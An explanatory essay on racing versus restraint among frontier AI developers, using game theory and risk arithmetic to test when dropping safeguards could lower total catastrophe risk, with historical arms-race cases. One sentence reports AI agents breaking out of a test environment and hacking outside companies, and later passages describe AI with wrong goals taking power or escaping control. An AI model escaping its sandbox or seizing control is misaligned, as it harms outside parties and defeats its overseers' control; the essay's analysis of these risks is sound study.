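# Racing or restraint among frontier AI developers, and when dropping safeguards would be rational

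## The choice between speed and safeguards, and the games that describe it

A frontier developer is a company that trains artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest level of capability. It can race, developing as fast as possible and cutting safeguards that slow the work, or it can choose restraint, accepting slower development to keep or strengthen its safeguards. Safeguards are the tests, security measures, limits on use and delays that lower the chance that a developer's AI causes a catastrophe, for instance by helping someone build a weapon of mass destruction or by escaping human control. They slow development or cost money, and the benefit to the developer depends heavily on what its rivals do. People who argue about AI races therefore often use game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on the choices of others.

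### The frontier at the end of 2026

Only a few companies develop frontier AI. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that six American companies signed voluntary safety commitments with the White House on September 29, 2026: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. Nvidia mainly sells the chips on which the others train their models, and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is now part of SpaceX. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Musk's company as the four biggest. Chinese developers are not far behind, and many of them release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on an index kept by the research group Epoch AI. A developer with a lead that small can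 lose it during one long round of testing.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, describe safety as a tax on capability, and recent events give some idea of its size. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had broken out of a test environment and hacked at least two outside companies. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach forced the company to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In September he said OpenAI had too much safety work to do to go public that year. Safety testing also uses processors that could be training the next model. OpenAI once promised a fifth of its secured computing power to a team working on the control of future systems, but it reportedly broke that promise, and it disbanded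 the team in 2024, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) note in *Against racing to AGI*.

These costs have to be weighed against the benefits of finishing first. The finish line is usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most or all human cognitive work. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) lists the expected advantages as influence over standards, access to new markets, geopolitical leverage and military strength. It cites an estimate that AI could be worth $17.1 to $25.6 trillion a year worldwide.

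Some people expect the winner to gain far more than market share. AI systems that help to build better AI systems could set off an "intelligence explosion", in which a small lead quickly becomes a huge one. Whoever controlled the result might hold a "decisive strategic advantage", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for superiority great enough to dominate the world. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes President Trump expressing the idea: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" But a narrow lead might not bring that much power, partly because a rival may be able to steal the leading model.

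### One table, two developers

Game theorists start by stripping a situation down to players, the strategies open to each, and payoffs, which are numbers for how much each player values each outcome. Take two developers, A and B. Each chooses restraint or racing without knowing what the other will choose. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use these payoffs to set out the view that they go on to attack:

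| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **A races** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

Only the order of the numbers in the table matters. If B restrains, A gets 3 by restraining and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by restraining and 2 by racing. Racing is therefore A's dominant strategy, meaning that it is best for A whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both race and each gets 2, although each would have got 3 if both had restrained.

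That outcome is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player can gain by changing only its own choice. A developer that switched to restraint alone would fall from 2 to 0. Mutual restraint is not an equilibrium, since either developer could rise from 3 to 4 by racing. This game is the prisoner's dilemma, which two mathematicians at the RAND Corporation devised in 1950. It predicts that the developers will race even if both understand that this makes them worse off, and that an unenforced promise to slow down won't stop them. Only a change in the payoffs can help, such as a penalty for racing.

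Many people in the industry talk as if they were in this situation. In 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition saying that "intense competitive pressure" prevented any company from slowing down alone. Axios called this a classic prisoner's dilemma.

### The same table with other numbers

Small changes to the payoffs give two other games. Each column of the table below lists A's payoffs, and B's are symmetric.

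| | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Chicken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| A races, B restrains | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| A restrains, B races | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The stag hunt is named for hunters who can bring down a stag only together, while each can catch a rabbit alone. If B restrains, A now does best to restrain as well (a payoff of 3 rather than 2). If B races, A still does best to race (1 rather than 0). So there are two equilibria, one where both restrain and one where both race. Both developers prefer the first, but each might race for fear that the other will.

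With these payoffs, A should show restraint if it thinks B is more than 50% likely to do the same. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) calls the game a trust dilemma and applies it to the United States and China. It gives mutual restraint a value of 10 and keeps the other three payoffs, which lowers the break-even probability to one in nine. The worse a race is compared with joint restraint, the less trust A needs to show restraint, and inspections that catch most cheating might be good enough.

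The case for moving from the first column to the second depends on what racing would lead to. Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, argued in Time in 2023 that AI differs from an ordinary arms race because the winner may be the AI itself. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum work towards this view in steps. They cut the payoff for mutual racing from 2 to 1, because haste adds to the danger, and the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, because winning may not bring dominance. They conclude that racing is no longer dominant. It is no longer strictly dominant, but it is still weakly dominant, because racing and restraint both give 3 if the rival shows restraint, and racing is still better if the rival races. The payoff for racing alone has to fall below 3 before a developer does better by matching a rival's restraint.

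In chicken, two drivers head straight for each other and the first to swerve loses face. Mutual racing is now the worst outcome for both developers. If B races, A prefers yielding, which gives it 1, to racing, which gives it 0, but if B yields, A prefers to race. In the stable outcomes, one developer races and the other holds back, and each wants to be the one that races. A developer therefore gains by convincing its rival that it cannot or will not slow down. A reputation for caution would help in a stag hunt, but here it encourages the rival to race. In another equilibrium, each developer races half the time, so both race a quarter of the time.

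*GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of test scenarios for AI models, treats capability races as a prisoner's dilemma, brinkmanship as chicken, and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. Frontier developers do some of each, so naming the game does little to show whether dropping safeguards would be rational. That also requires a basis for the payoffs.

### A hazard that everyone shares

A factory fire hurts the company that caused it far more than its competitors. But if a developer lost control of a very powerful AI, the damage could reach its rivals, and everyone outside the race, as surely as the developer itself. This is a shared hazard, meaning a risk of catastrophe that strikes all developers, whichever of them causes it. A developer that races puts all the others at risk, and it can't protect itself from the risk they create just by being careful.

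Abraham and colleagues build this into a simple model of two countries, which works equally well for two companies. The first to reach AGI gets a large prize and the second a smaller one. If either accelerates, both suffer a shared harm. Suppose the prizes are 10 and 2, and a racer beats a restrained rival three times in four. When both restrain, each has an even chance of winning and expects 6. A developer that races alone expects 8, minus the shared harm. If that harm is 1, racing alone yields 7, which is better than the 6 from mutual restraint, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If the harm is 3, racing alone yields only 5, and the game is a stag hunt.

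Now suppose the rival is already racing. Restraint brings an expected prize of 4 and racing brings 6. The shared loss from a catastrophe is subtracted from both, because the hazard exists either way, so racing is better by 2 whether that loss is 3 or 3,000. In this model, a bigger catastrophe makes mutual restraint stable, but mutual racing also remains stable however large the catastrophe is.

That result assumes that two racers are no more dangerous than one. Suppose instead that the shared loss is 1 when one developer races and 4 when both do. A developer facing a racer then gets 2 by racing and 3 by yielding, so the game is chicken. To know which game it is in, a developer therefore has to estimate its marginal risk, the risk it adds beyond what other developers' systems already pose.

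### Why the choice of game decides most of the dispute

Someone who thinks the race is a prisoner's dilemma will see a voluntary slowdown as naive and ask for enforcement, while someone who thinks it is a stag hunt will expect the slowdown to be workable if each side can check on the other. The two often agree on nearly all the facts but disagree about how bad a catastrophe would be compared with the value of winning.

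The essay *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* turns that difference into a formula. W is the value of winning and D is the badness of catastrophe, both measured from a world in which nobody builds the technology. The game becomes a stag hunt once the chance of catastrophe exceeds W / (W + D). If catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 50%. If it is nine times as bad, the threshold is 10%, and Musk and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, have both publicly put the chance of catastrophe at least that high. The formula leaves out how bad it would be to lose the race, because whether the game is a stag hunt depends on whether a developer would race against a rival that has stopped. One reader objected that the people who decide might set W very high, since success could mean escaping ageing and death. The objection is serious, because nobody can observe W or D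 directly, and a leader who values winning enough is back in the prisoner's dilemma.

The threshold also depends on what restraint means. In the essay's model, a mutual pause means that nobody wins anything, so at a 15% chance of catastrophe, D must be about 5.7 times W before restraint can hold. Roussel and colleagues use the same 15%, but in their model a pause only delays the prize, and one side still wins it safely. For two evenly matched states, with a winner-take-all prize and little uncertainty about the technology, their formulas give a threshold of about 1.6. Above about 8.9, restraint is best even against a rival that races. In these models, slowing down is therefore easier to sustain than stopping for good.

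Roussel and colleagues also drop the assumption that both sides face the same payoffs. Restraint may then be best for a leader that is likely to win anyway, even when racing is best for the laggard, which has little to lose.

### Two meanings of "rational"

All these payoffs measure what a player wants for itself. For a company, the natural measure is profit, and a choice is rational in this sense if it brings the most expected profit given what rivals do. Restraint can be rational in this sense. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study firms that care about a disaster only because it would end their profits, and find conditions under which they hold back. They add that firms would restrain themselves more readily if they also counted society's losses.

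In the other sense, a choice is rational if it lowers the total risk of catastrophe from all developers together, regardless of who makes or loses money.

A choice that serves a developer's own interests can easily raise the total risk to humanity, as an example from Katzke and Futerman illustrates with national security in place of profit. The United States is about to build superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, and estimates a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it estimates a 20% chance that China will build it instead, ending in either loss of control or Chinese domination, which it considers equally bad. Since 10% is less than 20%, it builds. But domination by a rival is not the end of humanity. If the Chinese project also had a 10% chance of losing control, holding back would leave a 2% chance of that disaster, against 10% from building. Building would lower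 this total risk only if the Chinese project were more than 50% likely to lose control.

A company can be in the same position. Racing may protect its revenue by keeping customers from leaving for a competitor, but it may also increase the danger for everyone. A developer might instead give up profit to race, believing that finishing before a more reckless rival lowers the total risk.

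## The argument for overtaking a reckless rival

The case for dropping safeguards in order to finish before a more reckless rival is the overtaking argument. Its goal is the lowest total risk of catastrophe, and in its strongest form it runs as follows:

1. A rival will soon build AI powerful enough to cause a catastrophe, whether or not this developer holds back.
2. The rival's AI would be clearly more dangerous than this developer's, even if this developer dropped its safeguards.
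3. Dropping safeguards would make this developer much more likely to finish first.
4. If this developer finished first without causing a catastrophe, the rival could no longer cause one.
5. The developer has no safer way to lower the total risk by as much.
6. The developer ought to do whatever makes the total risk lowest.

Therefore the developer should drop its safeguards and race.

Someone can accept this argument and also accept that safeguards work, that dropping them is dangerous, and that the developer may itself cause the catastrophe.

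A supporter can add that the developer would give up less safety than it seems. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing, report the argument that researchers may need very capable models to learn how to control them, and that such models can do some of the research themselves. If so, a delay at today's level of capability adds little safety. That is a reason to cut delays, but not to weaken security or run fewer tests.

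Others would deny that only the total matters. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, lists reasons in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* why a developer might drop out of a race that others will continue. It might find it unacceptable to be the one that destroys humanity, even if someone else is going to do it anyway. Or it might want to act as it hopes everyone in its position would. A developer that thinks this way can refuse to race even if racing would improve the total.

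### Who has argued something like it

OpenAI's founders used part of the argument before the company existed. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* includes a May 2015 email in which Altman told Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. A year later Musk wrote of Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, "If they win, it will be really bad news", according to Tom's Hardware's *Musk's concerns over Google DeepMind AI dictatorship revealed in emails from 2016*. He feared that DeepMind's chief might create a dictatorship, which is a different danger from an accident.

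Anthropic explains its own existence in a similar way. In a passage that Lawfare quotes, the company calls its work a "calculated bet" that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have developers focused on safety at the frontier than to leave the frontier to others. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* summarises the blogger Scott Alexander's related fear that criticism would mostly discourage the most careful companies, so that "the reckless ones will get there first".

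These are all reasons for a careful developer to take part in the race, but not to stop being careful. The research group METR came closer to justifying that in 2023, when it proposed that company safety policies let a developer continue under unsafe conditions if it judged the risks from other developers unacceptably high and had exhausted other ways to prevent them. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a 2026 post by the Anthropic employee who led the rewriting of the company's policy, quotes this proposal and still broadly supports it.

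People who write about the United States and China usually argue for racing with a different goal. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* quotes two of them. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, warned in 2024 that a country a few months behind might be left behind for good. The commentator Hunter Ash wrote in 2026 that a country that holds back is lost if the other side secretly builds AI and aligns it, meaning that the AI does what its makers intend. Ash fears a rival that succeeds, whereas the overtaking argument is about a rival that fails to align its AI and brings disaster on everyone.

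In a 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei said that if the United States and China were evenly matched, Americans would have to worry both that China's AI was unsafe and that China would use it to dominate them.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) distinguishes Anthropic's "Race to the Top" strategy from the overtaking argument, despite the similar-sounding name. He describes a strategy in which a company shows by example that responsible practices are possible, and competition for staff, customers and good publicity then pushes other companies to copy them. He writes that this is not a matter of "rushing to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI". When someone joins Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, Amodei asks them to explain this to the companies they turned down. He says that after a few such messages, those companies almost always take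 more interest in the practice.

Two months earlier, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he had described the same strategy as a middle way between leaving AI to authoritarian powers and building it recklessly fast. He still thinks that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", which is a reason to stay in the race. But he also writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely. A developer following the overtaking argument would continue even then if it expected its rival to do worse.

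### The arithmetic

Whether dropping safeguards lowers the total risk depends on four quantities:

- **w** is the developer's chance of finishing first.
- **p** is the chance that its AI causes a catastrophe if it finishes first.
- **R** is the chance that the rival's AI causes a catastrophe if the rival finishes first.
- **k** is the chance that the developer, by finishing first safely, stops the catastrophe that the rival would otherwise cause.

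The total risk is then

Total risk = w[p + (1 − p)(1 − k)R] + (1 − w)R

The part with the square brackets covers the cases in which the developer wins and a catastrophe follows, caused either by its own AI or, if that AI is safe, by the rival's later one. The last part covers the cases in which the rival wins.

Suppose R is 0.5 and k is 1, so that a safe victory removes all danger from the rival. Suppose also that dropping safeguards triples the developer's chance of winning and makes its AI five times as dangerous. These numbers, like the others used with the formula here, are illustrations, not estimates of any real company's risk.

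| | Keeps safeguards | Drops safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of finishing first (w) | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Chance that its AI causes a catastrophe if first (p) | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Risk from the developer (w × p) | 0.01 | 0.15 |
| Risk from the rival ((1 − w) × R) | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| **Total risk** | **0.41** | **0.35** |

In this case, dropping safeguards lowers the total risk of catastrophe by six percentage points. The developer becomes fifteen times as likely to cause a catastrophe itself, but it halves the risk from the rival, which was much larger to begin with. A developer that considered only the risk it creates itself would wrongly keep its safeguards.

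### How dangerous the rival has to be

With k at 1, the total risk is simply wp + (1 − w)R. Dropping safeguards is better if this sum is smaller without safeguards than with them:

w(drop)p(drop) + [1 − w(drop)]R < w(keep)p(keep) + [1 − w(keep)]R

Moving every term with R to the right-hand side gives

w(drop)p(drop) − w(keep)p(keep) < [w(drop) − w(keep)]R

and dividing by the gain in the chance of winning gives the threshold:

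R > p(drop) + w(keep)[p(drop) − p(keep)] / [w(drop) − w(keep)]

In the example, this is 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.2 / 0.4, or 0.35. The rival's AI must be more than 35% likely to cause a catastrophe, even though the developer's own AI has only a 25% chance of causing one without safeguards.

The extra ten points come from races that the developer would have won anyway. It had a 20% chance of winning with its safeguards in place, and in those cases dropping them gains nothing and raises the risk from 5% to 25%. Dropping safeguards makes up for this added risk only if the rival is clearly more dangerous than the developer would be without them.

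This makes the argument weakest for a developer that is already ahead. If a leader has a 50% chance of winning with safeguards and a 70% chance without them, and the risks from its AI are the same as before, the threshold rises to 0.75. For a developer with no chance of winning unless it cuts safeguards, the threshold falls to 0.25, which is the risk from its own AI without safeguards.

The other inputs matter just as much. If R stays at 0.5, dropping safeguards is rational only if it raises the developer's chance of winning from 20% to more than 36%. The advantage also disappears if the developer has underestimated the danger of its own AI and p without safeguards is 0.35 or more.

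Carlsmith gives a simpler example with two countries, in which the chance of human extinction is 50% if yours builds superintelligence first and 60% if the rival does. If you expect the rival to rush, you have a strong reason to rush too, because building it first gives you both a lower risk of extinction and a world order you prefer.

That comparison leaves out the chance that you might win without rushing. Suppose a careful effort would carry a 10% risk and have a 20% chance of winning, while a rushed one would have a 60% chance of winning. The total risk is then 50% if you are careful and 54% if you rush. Rushing would lower the total risk only if your careful effort had less than a 12% chance of winning. So even at these very high levels of risk, a somewhat more dangerous rival may not justify rushing.

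Carlsmith uses the example mainly to show how much depends on what the rival does. He supposes that the risk of extinction might fall to 10% if neither country rushes. Rushing against a rival that is holding back would then add 40 percentage points to that risk.

### When finishing first does not stop the rival

The example has so far assumed that a safe victory ends the danger. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* also assumes this, because it takes the first superintelligence to be able to defeat any later one or prevent anyone from building it. But the rival might keep working after it loses, and its AI might still cause a catastrophe a few months later than it otherwise would have.

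If k is 0.5, so that a safe victory stops only half of the catastrophes that the rival would have caused, the total risk is 0.4575 with safeguards and 0.4625 without them. Keeping them is now slightly better. The switch comes when k is about 0.54. The lower k is, the more dangerous the rival has to be before dropping safeguards helps:

| Chance that a safe victory stops the rival's catastrophe (k) | R must be above |
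|---|---|
| 1 | 0.35 |
| 0.75 | 0.42 |
| 0.5 | 0.52 |
| 0.25 | 0.68 |
| 0 | 1 (impossible) |

The result in the bottom row does not depend on the numbers in the example. If finishing first does nothing to stop the rival, the developer only adds a second source of danger. The total risk is then R + wp(1 − R), and dropping safeguards can only increase it, because doing so raises both w and p. The argument for dropping safeguards therefore depends on how a winner would stop a rival, which is the main subject of the next section.

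The formula also favors the overtaking argument because it counts the danger from a rival that comes second but not the danger from the developer if it comes second itself. A developer that drops its safeguards and still loses may go on to finish its own unguarded system. As Carlsmith points out, one developer's attempt to control its AI may fail where another's succeeds. If the rival's safe victory also has only a 50% chance of stopping a catastrophe from the developer's system, the totals become 0.4675 with safeguards and 0.4875 without. The value of k at which dropping safeguards becomes the better choice rises from 0.54 to about 0.63.

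### When the rival speeds up in reply

In the example, the rival acts the same whether or not the developer drops its safeguards. A real rival might notice, cut some of its own safeguards and work faster. Suppose this raises R from 0.5 to 0.6 and lowers the developer's chance of winning without safeguards from 0.6 to 0.5. With k back at 1, dropping safeguards gives 0.5 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.425. Keeping them still gives 0.41, because the rival then has no new reason to hurry.

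Neither change is enough alone. Dropping safeguards gives 0.39 if only the rival's risk rises, and 0.375 if only the developer's chance of winning falls. But the two changes are likely to happen together, because a rival that cuts safeguards to go faster becomes both more dangerous and harder to beat.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect a similar response between countries. They do not think any opponent is certain to race no matter what, so they take no position on what a country should do in that case. A country that races because it believes a race is inevitable may bring one about, by convincing its opponent that racing is necessary or that a joint slowdown was never possible.

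When one company slows down, its rivals may slow down too, but by less. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models several developers that share a risk of catastrophe while competing for a commercial prize. When one of them adopts the slower pace that would be best for the group, the others slow only part of the way. Gan adds that under other prize structures they might not slow at all. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* takes the more pessimistic view that some companies not far behind the frontier would treat another's pause as an opportunity.

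A supporter of overtaking can use that pessimism. A rival that ignores everyone else and has already cut every safeguard it can cannot speed up in response, so R and w stay the same. The objection is therefore stronger the more safeguards a rival still has to cut. All of today's frontier developers do at least some safety work, so a rival with safeguards left to cut is easier to find among them than one without.

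A developer can also easily mistake a careful rival for a reckless one. Writing in Time, Grace compares AI development to a crowd standing on thin ice, with riches on the far shore. Everyone could get there by walking carefully. But one person thinks Bob might sprint, and reasons that although sprinting might break the ice, "I bet I can sprint more carefully than Bob".

Two developers can increase the risk of catastrophe if each overestimates the danger of the other's AI. Suppose they are identical, and each one's AI has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe with safeguards and a 25% chance without them. Each wrongly believes that the other's chance is 50% and, as in the first example, puts its own chance of winning at 20% with safeguards and 60% without. From these figures, each correctly calculates that dropping its safeguards would cut the total risk from 41% to 35%, so both drop them.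 If the outcome depends only on the winner's AI, the true risk rises from 5% to 25%.

### Safer ways to get the same reduction

Even a developer that is right about its rival should compare dropping safeguards with its other options. In the first example, two other changes would lower the total risk just as much without any loss of safety.

The developer could improve its chance of winning while keeping its safeguards. Raising that chance from 20% to 33% would bring the total risk to 35%, the same as dropping the safeguards. Amodei's case for export controls on advanced chips follows this logic. He told ChinaTalk that a country can stay ahead by accelerating or by holding its adversary back, but that the more it accelerates, the less time it has to be careful. With a two-year lead over China, he said, American developers might be able to spend six months making their own systems safe. He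 admitted that the plan might be futile. It also depends on governments, since a company can only ask for export controls.

The developer could instead make the rival less dangerous. If R fell from 50% to 42.5% while the developer kept its safeguards, the total risk would again be 35%. The Race to the Top aims to lower R. Amodei said in 2024 that he wanted to move the industry "in a direction where everyone can be the good guy", according to TIME's *Inside Anthropic*. A developer that drops its safeguards loses much of this influence because it no longer sets an example.

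The method also may not work on every rival. Amodei's evidence for it is his own experience of recruitment. A company that wants to hire the same engineers has a reason to respond, but a state-run laboratory or a company indifferent to its reputation may not. Amodei also acknowledges that the leading company has the most power to raise others' standards but speeds up the whole field by being ahead.

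## What must be true for overtaking to prevent the catastrophe

A developer deciding whether to drop safeguards to overtake a rival has to rely on its own estimates of how dangerous the rival is, how much speed it would gain, what it could do if it won, and how safe its own rushed AI would be. If any of these estimates is wrong, the developer may think a choice lowers the total risk when it raises it.

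### Races against rivals that were not racing

Twice in the twentieth century, American experts urged their government to outrun a totalitarian enemy that had decided not to run.

German scientists were the first to split a heavy atom, and refugee physicists such as Leo Szilard feared that Hitler would get an atomic bomb before anyone else. Szilard and Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt in August 1939, and Roosevelt approved an atomic program in October 1941. But in June 1942 Hitler decided against a similar effort. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* (2022), his advisers expected a bomb to take three or four years, too late to affect the war, and Germany needed the materials and workers for other weapons. The American program, the Manhattan Project, cost 0.4% of the country's economic output in 1944.

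The Allies learned late how far Germany had got towards a bomb. The general in charge of the Manhattan Project sent an intelligence team, the Alsos Mission, to find out. By November 1944 its head, Samuel Goudsmit, had concluded that Germany had no bomb and was unlikely to have one soon, according to the Nuclear Museum's *The Race for the Bomb*. Goudsmit later wrote that his team had "irrefutable documentary evidence" of this eight months before the first American test, as quoted in the U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944*. The physicist Joseph Rotblat, who had joined the project only because he feared a German bomb, asked to leave, but few of his colleagues did the same.

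The second case began in 1957, when the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which can carry a nuclear warhead to another continent, and launched the Sputnik satellite. That November an official report warned of a "missile gap". *Are you really in a race?*, an essay on both cases, says that the US Air Force and the CIA expected the Soviet Union to have several hundred ICBMs by 1960 or 1961. In September 1961 the official estimate was still 50 to 100 launchers. A memo from that month, published by the State Department, called this "probably too high" and said opinions ranged from "a few" to 125. Daniel Ellsberg, then an analyst at the RAND Corporation, later wrote that the true count was four. The United States had about forty ICBMs.

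An essay from the CIA (1975) attributes the overestimate of Soviet missiles to an "information gap of major proportions", which spies, intercepted messages and photographs closed only in late 1961. The revised estimate, in the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate*, drew on the first definite sighting of Soviet missile bases. In April 1960 an intelligence working group had already found only one operational launch site, while the official forecast for mid-1961 was 140 to 200 missiles. The Army and Navy also dissented, but officials sidelined them. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the overestimate by boasting that his factories turned out missiles "like sausages", since a rival that bluffs about its strength also appears to be racing.

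*Are you really in a race?* suggests that the American sprints brought the atomic bomb forward by perhaps a decade and the build-up of ICBMs by around five years. These are guesses about what would otherwise have happened. The Manhattan Project also helped a later rival. Soviet spies stole its secrets, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

Someone who favors overtaking can answer that the scientists made the right decision in 1942. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists agrees, given how little they knew. If Hitler might soon have been the only person with atomic weapons, even a modest chance of that was a strong reason to hurry. The essay's two misjudged races also don't show how often such fears are wrong, because they were chosen for being mistakes. American officials erred in the other direction too, expecting the Soviet bomb years later than it came. But fear of Germany could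 justify the project only until the fear proved groundless, and by then the project no longer depended on it.

The evidence about China today is mixed. Rendall and colleagues see neither the secrecy of the nuclear arms race nor any public sign that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum noted in 2025 that researchers still moved between the leading laboratories and between countries, which they would not expect in a real race. But Roussel and colleagues report that the chief executive of the Chinese technology company Alibaba announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. Outsiders cannot count algorithms as easily as they can photograph missile bases, and a country can fake progress in AI more easily than it can fake a missile.

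Nobody doubts that the American companies are close rivals. To justify dropping its own safeguards, a developer has to establish that one of the others is reckless enough to warrant it.

### How much speed the safeguards cost

The lead among frontier developers can change. Anthropic started years after OpenAI, but *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) describes it as the company now winning the race.

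The gap between American and Chinese models seems to be a matter of months. The best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. A developer may be further ahead than this if it has not released its strongest model.

Such small gaps are the best evidence that a developer could overtake in time. In Roussel and colleagues' model, two states are most tempted to cut corners when they are nearly level.

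But a developer has to know how much time it would gain by dropping a safeguard. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, forecasts the effect of one safeguard, a waiting period before a company may use a new model to help build the next one. He expects a wait of 60 to 90 days to delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and to delay the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait, which Anthropic is trying out, would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four. Postponing the first and largest stage of a model's training by six weeks, while other research continues, would cause a delay of only two or three days.

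These forecasts are very uncertain, but they also show roughly how much a developer would gain by giving up each safeguard. A company four months behind would not catch up by dropping a 14-day wait. Dropping a 90-day wait might be enough, but the company would lose most of the time it had to discover that a new model was dangerous.

Catching up is also easier than getting ahead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that a follower can train its models on the leader's outputs, and that extra computing power and data may improve the leader's models less and less. Both help a developer catch up with a reckless rival, but they also help the rival catch up once the developer is ahead. The developer's lead has to last until one of them builds an AI powerful enough to decide the race, and nobody knows when that will be.

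### What a winner would have to do

Even if the developer finishes first and its AI is safe, the rival still has its staff, its chips and a model a few months behind. To prevent the catastrophe, the winner has to stop the rival's work, get a government to stop it, or protect the world from whatever the rival builds.

A company that sabotaged a competitor's data centers would be committing a crime, and might start a war if the competitor were Chinese. Getting a government to act is more realistic, but the outcome would then depend on the government. The most attractive possibility is to defend against the competitor's AI. Amodei writes that well-directed AI systems are likely to be among the best tools for defending against AI that someone else has built carelessly. Whether the defense would work depends on how much easier it is to attack, for example with a new biological weapon, than to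 defend, and the size of that advantage is unknown.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues in a passage quoted by Rendall and colleagues that the United States could "cash in" part of a healthy lead to get safety right. It could then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. Rendall and colleagues reply that this assumes China would not attack first, and that the United States could then either intimidate China into accepting the regime or overthrow its government without unacceptable harm. It also assumes that an American government would prioritize safety once it had won.

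A lead of a few months may be too short for any of this. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine AI advancing through numbered levels of capability, where a country with level 30 might dominate one with level 15 but not one with level 29. Winning a war also takes large numbers of weapons, which factories need time to build. The trailing country can try to steal the leader's model or sabotage the data centers that run it. Experts generally put AI companies at level 2 or 3 on a five-level scale of cybersecurity, where only level 5 keeps out the most capable states.

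A few months would also not be enough to make the winner's own next systems safe. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years. On either estimate, a winner that stopped to do the work would lose its lead before it finished.

There may be no single finish line to cross, either. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five ways in which advanced AI could cause a catastrophe:

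- AI systems with the wrong goals take power.
- Someone uses an obedient AI to dominate the world.
- A country starts a war to stop a rival from building AGI.
- Rapid changes pile up until society breaks down.
- People gradually hand over control to AI because competition rewards it.

Making the first AGI obey its owners prevents only the first of these dangers, and even that one could return with a later system. A developer that won the race safely would therefore have to stay ahead as others built new systems.

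### Why a decisive victory is also the most dangerous kind

The case for racing is strongest if the first superintelligence would make its owner unbeatable. In "The Manhattan Trap", Katzke and Futerman assume for the sake of argument that it would, and that governments are rational, well informed and mainly concerned with survival. They argue that under these assumptions, racing is extremely dangerous.

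Trying to overtake rivals could start a war. An AI that gave the United States a decisive advantage would have to overcome the nuclear weapons that now deter an attack on China or Russia. Those countries would have good reason to attack the project before it succeeded, perhaps with a limited strike on data centers. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to avoid this, each with a problem. Rivals who didn't understand what was at stake would have little reason to attack, but they wouldn't be racing either. Secrecy could protect the project, but it would need data centers far too large to hide. Rivals who thought they could still win might hold off, but the race would then be too close to leave anyone time for safety.

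China keeps pace if it can steal the American model. Preventing theft does not solve the problem, because it gives China more reason to attack.

The racers could also lose control of what they build. When capability rises gradually, other countries have time to keep up or interfere, so a decisive advantage probably requires a sudden leap. But a sudden leap leaves researchers the least time to learn how to control the new system, and they cannot overpower an AI that can defeat every army in the world.

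Even if the AI stays under control, the few people in charge of it would have the same advantage over their own country. Katzke and Futerman think that could end American democracy, which many supporters of racing want to protect.

Rendall and colleagues are less sure about the danger of war. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine either country attacking a nuclear power to stop research that looks harmless. But the argument about control does not depend on what foreign governments believe, and it applies to companies as well as countries.

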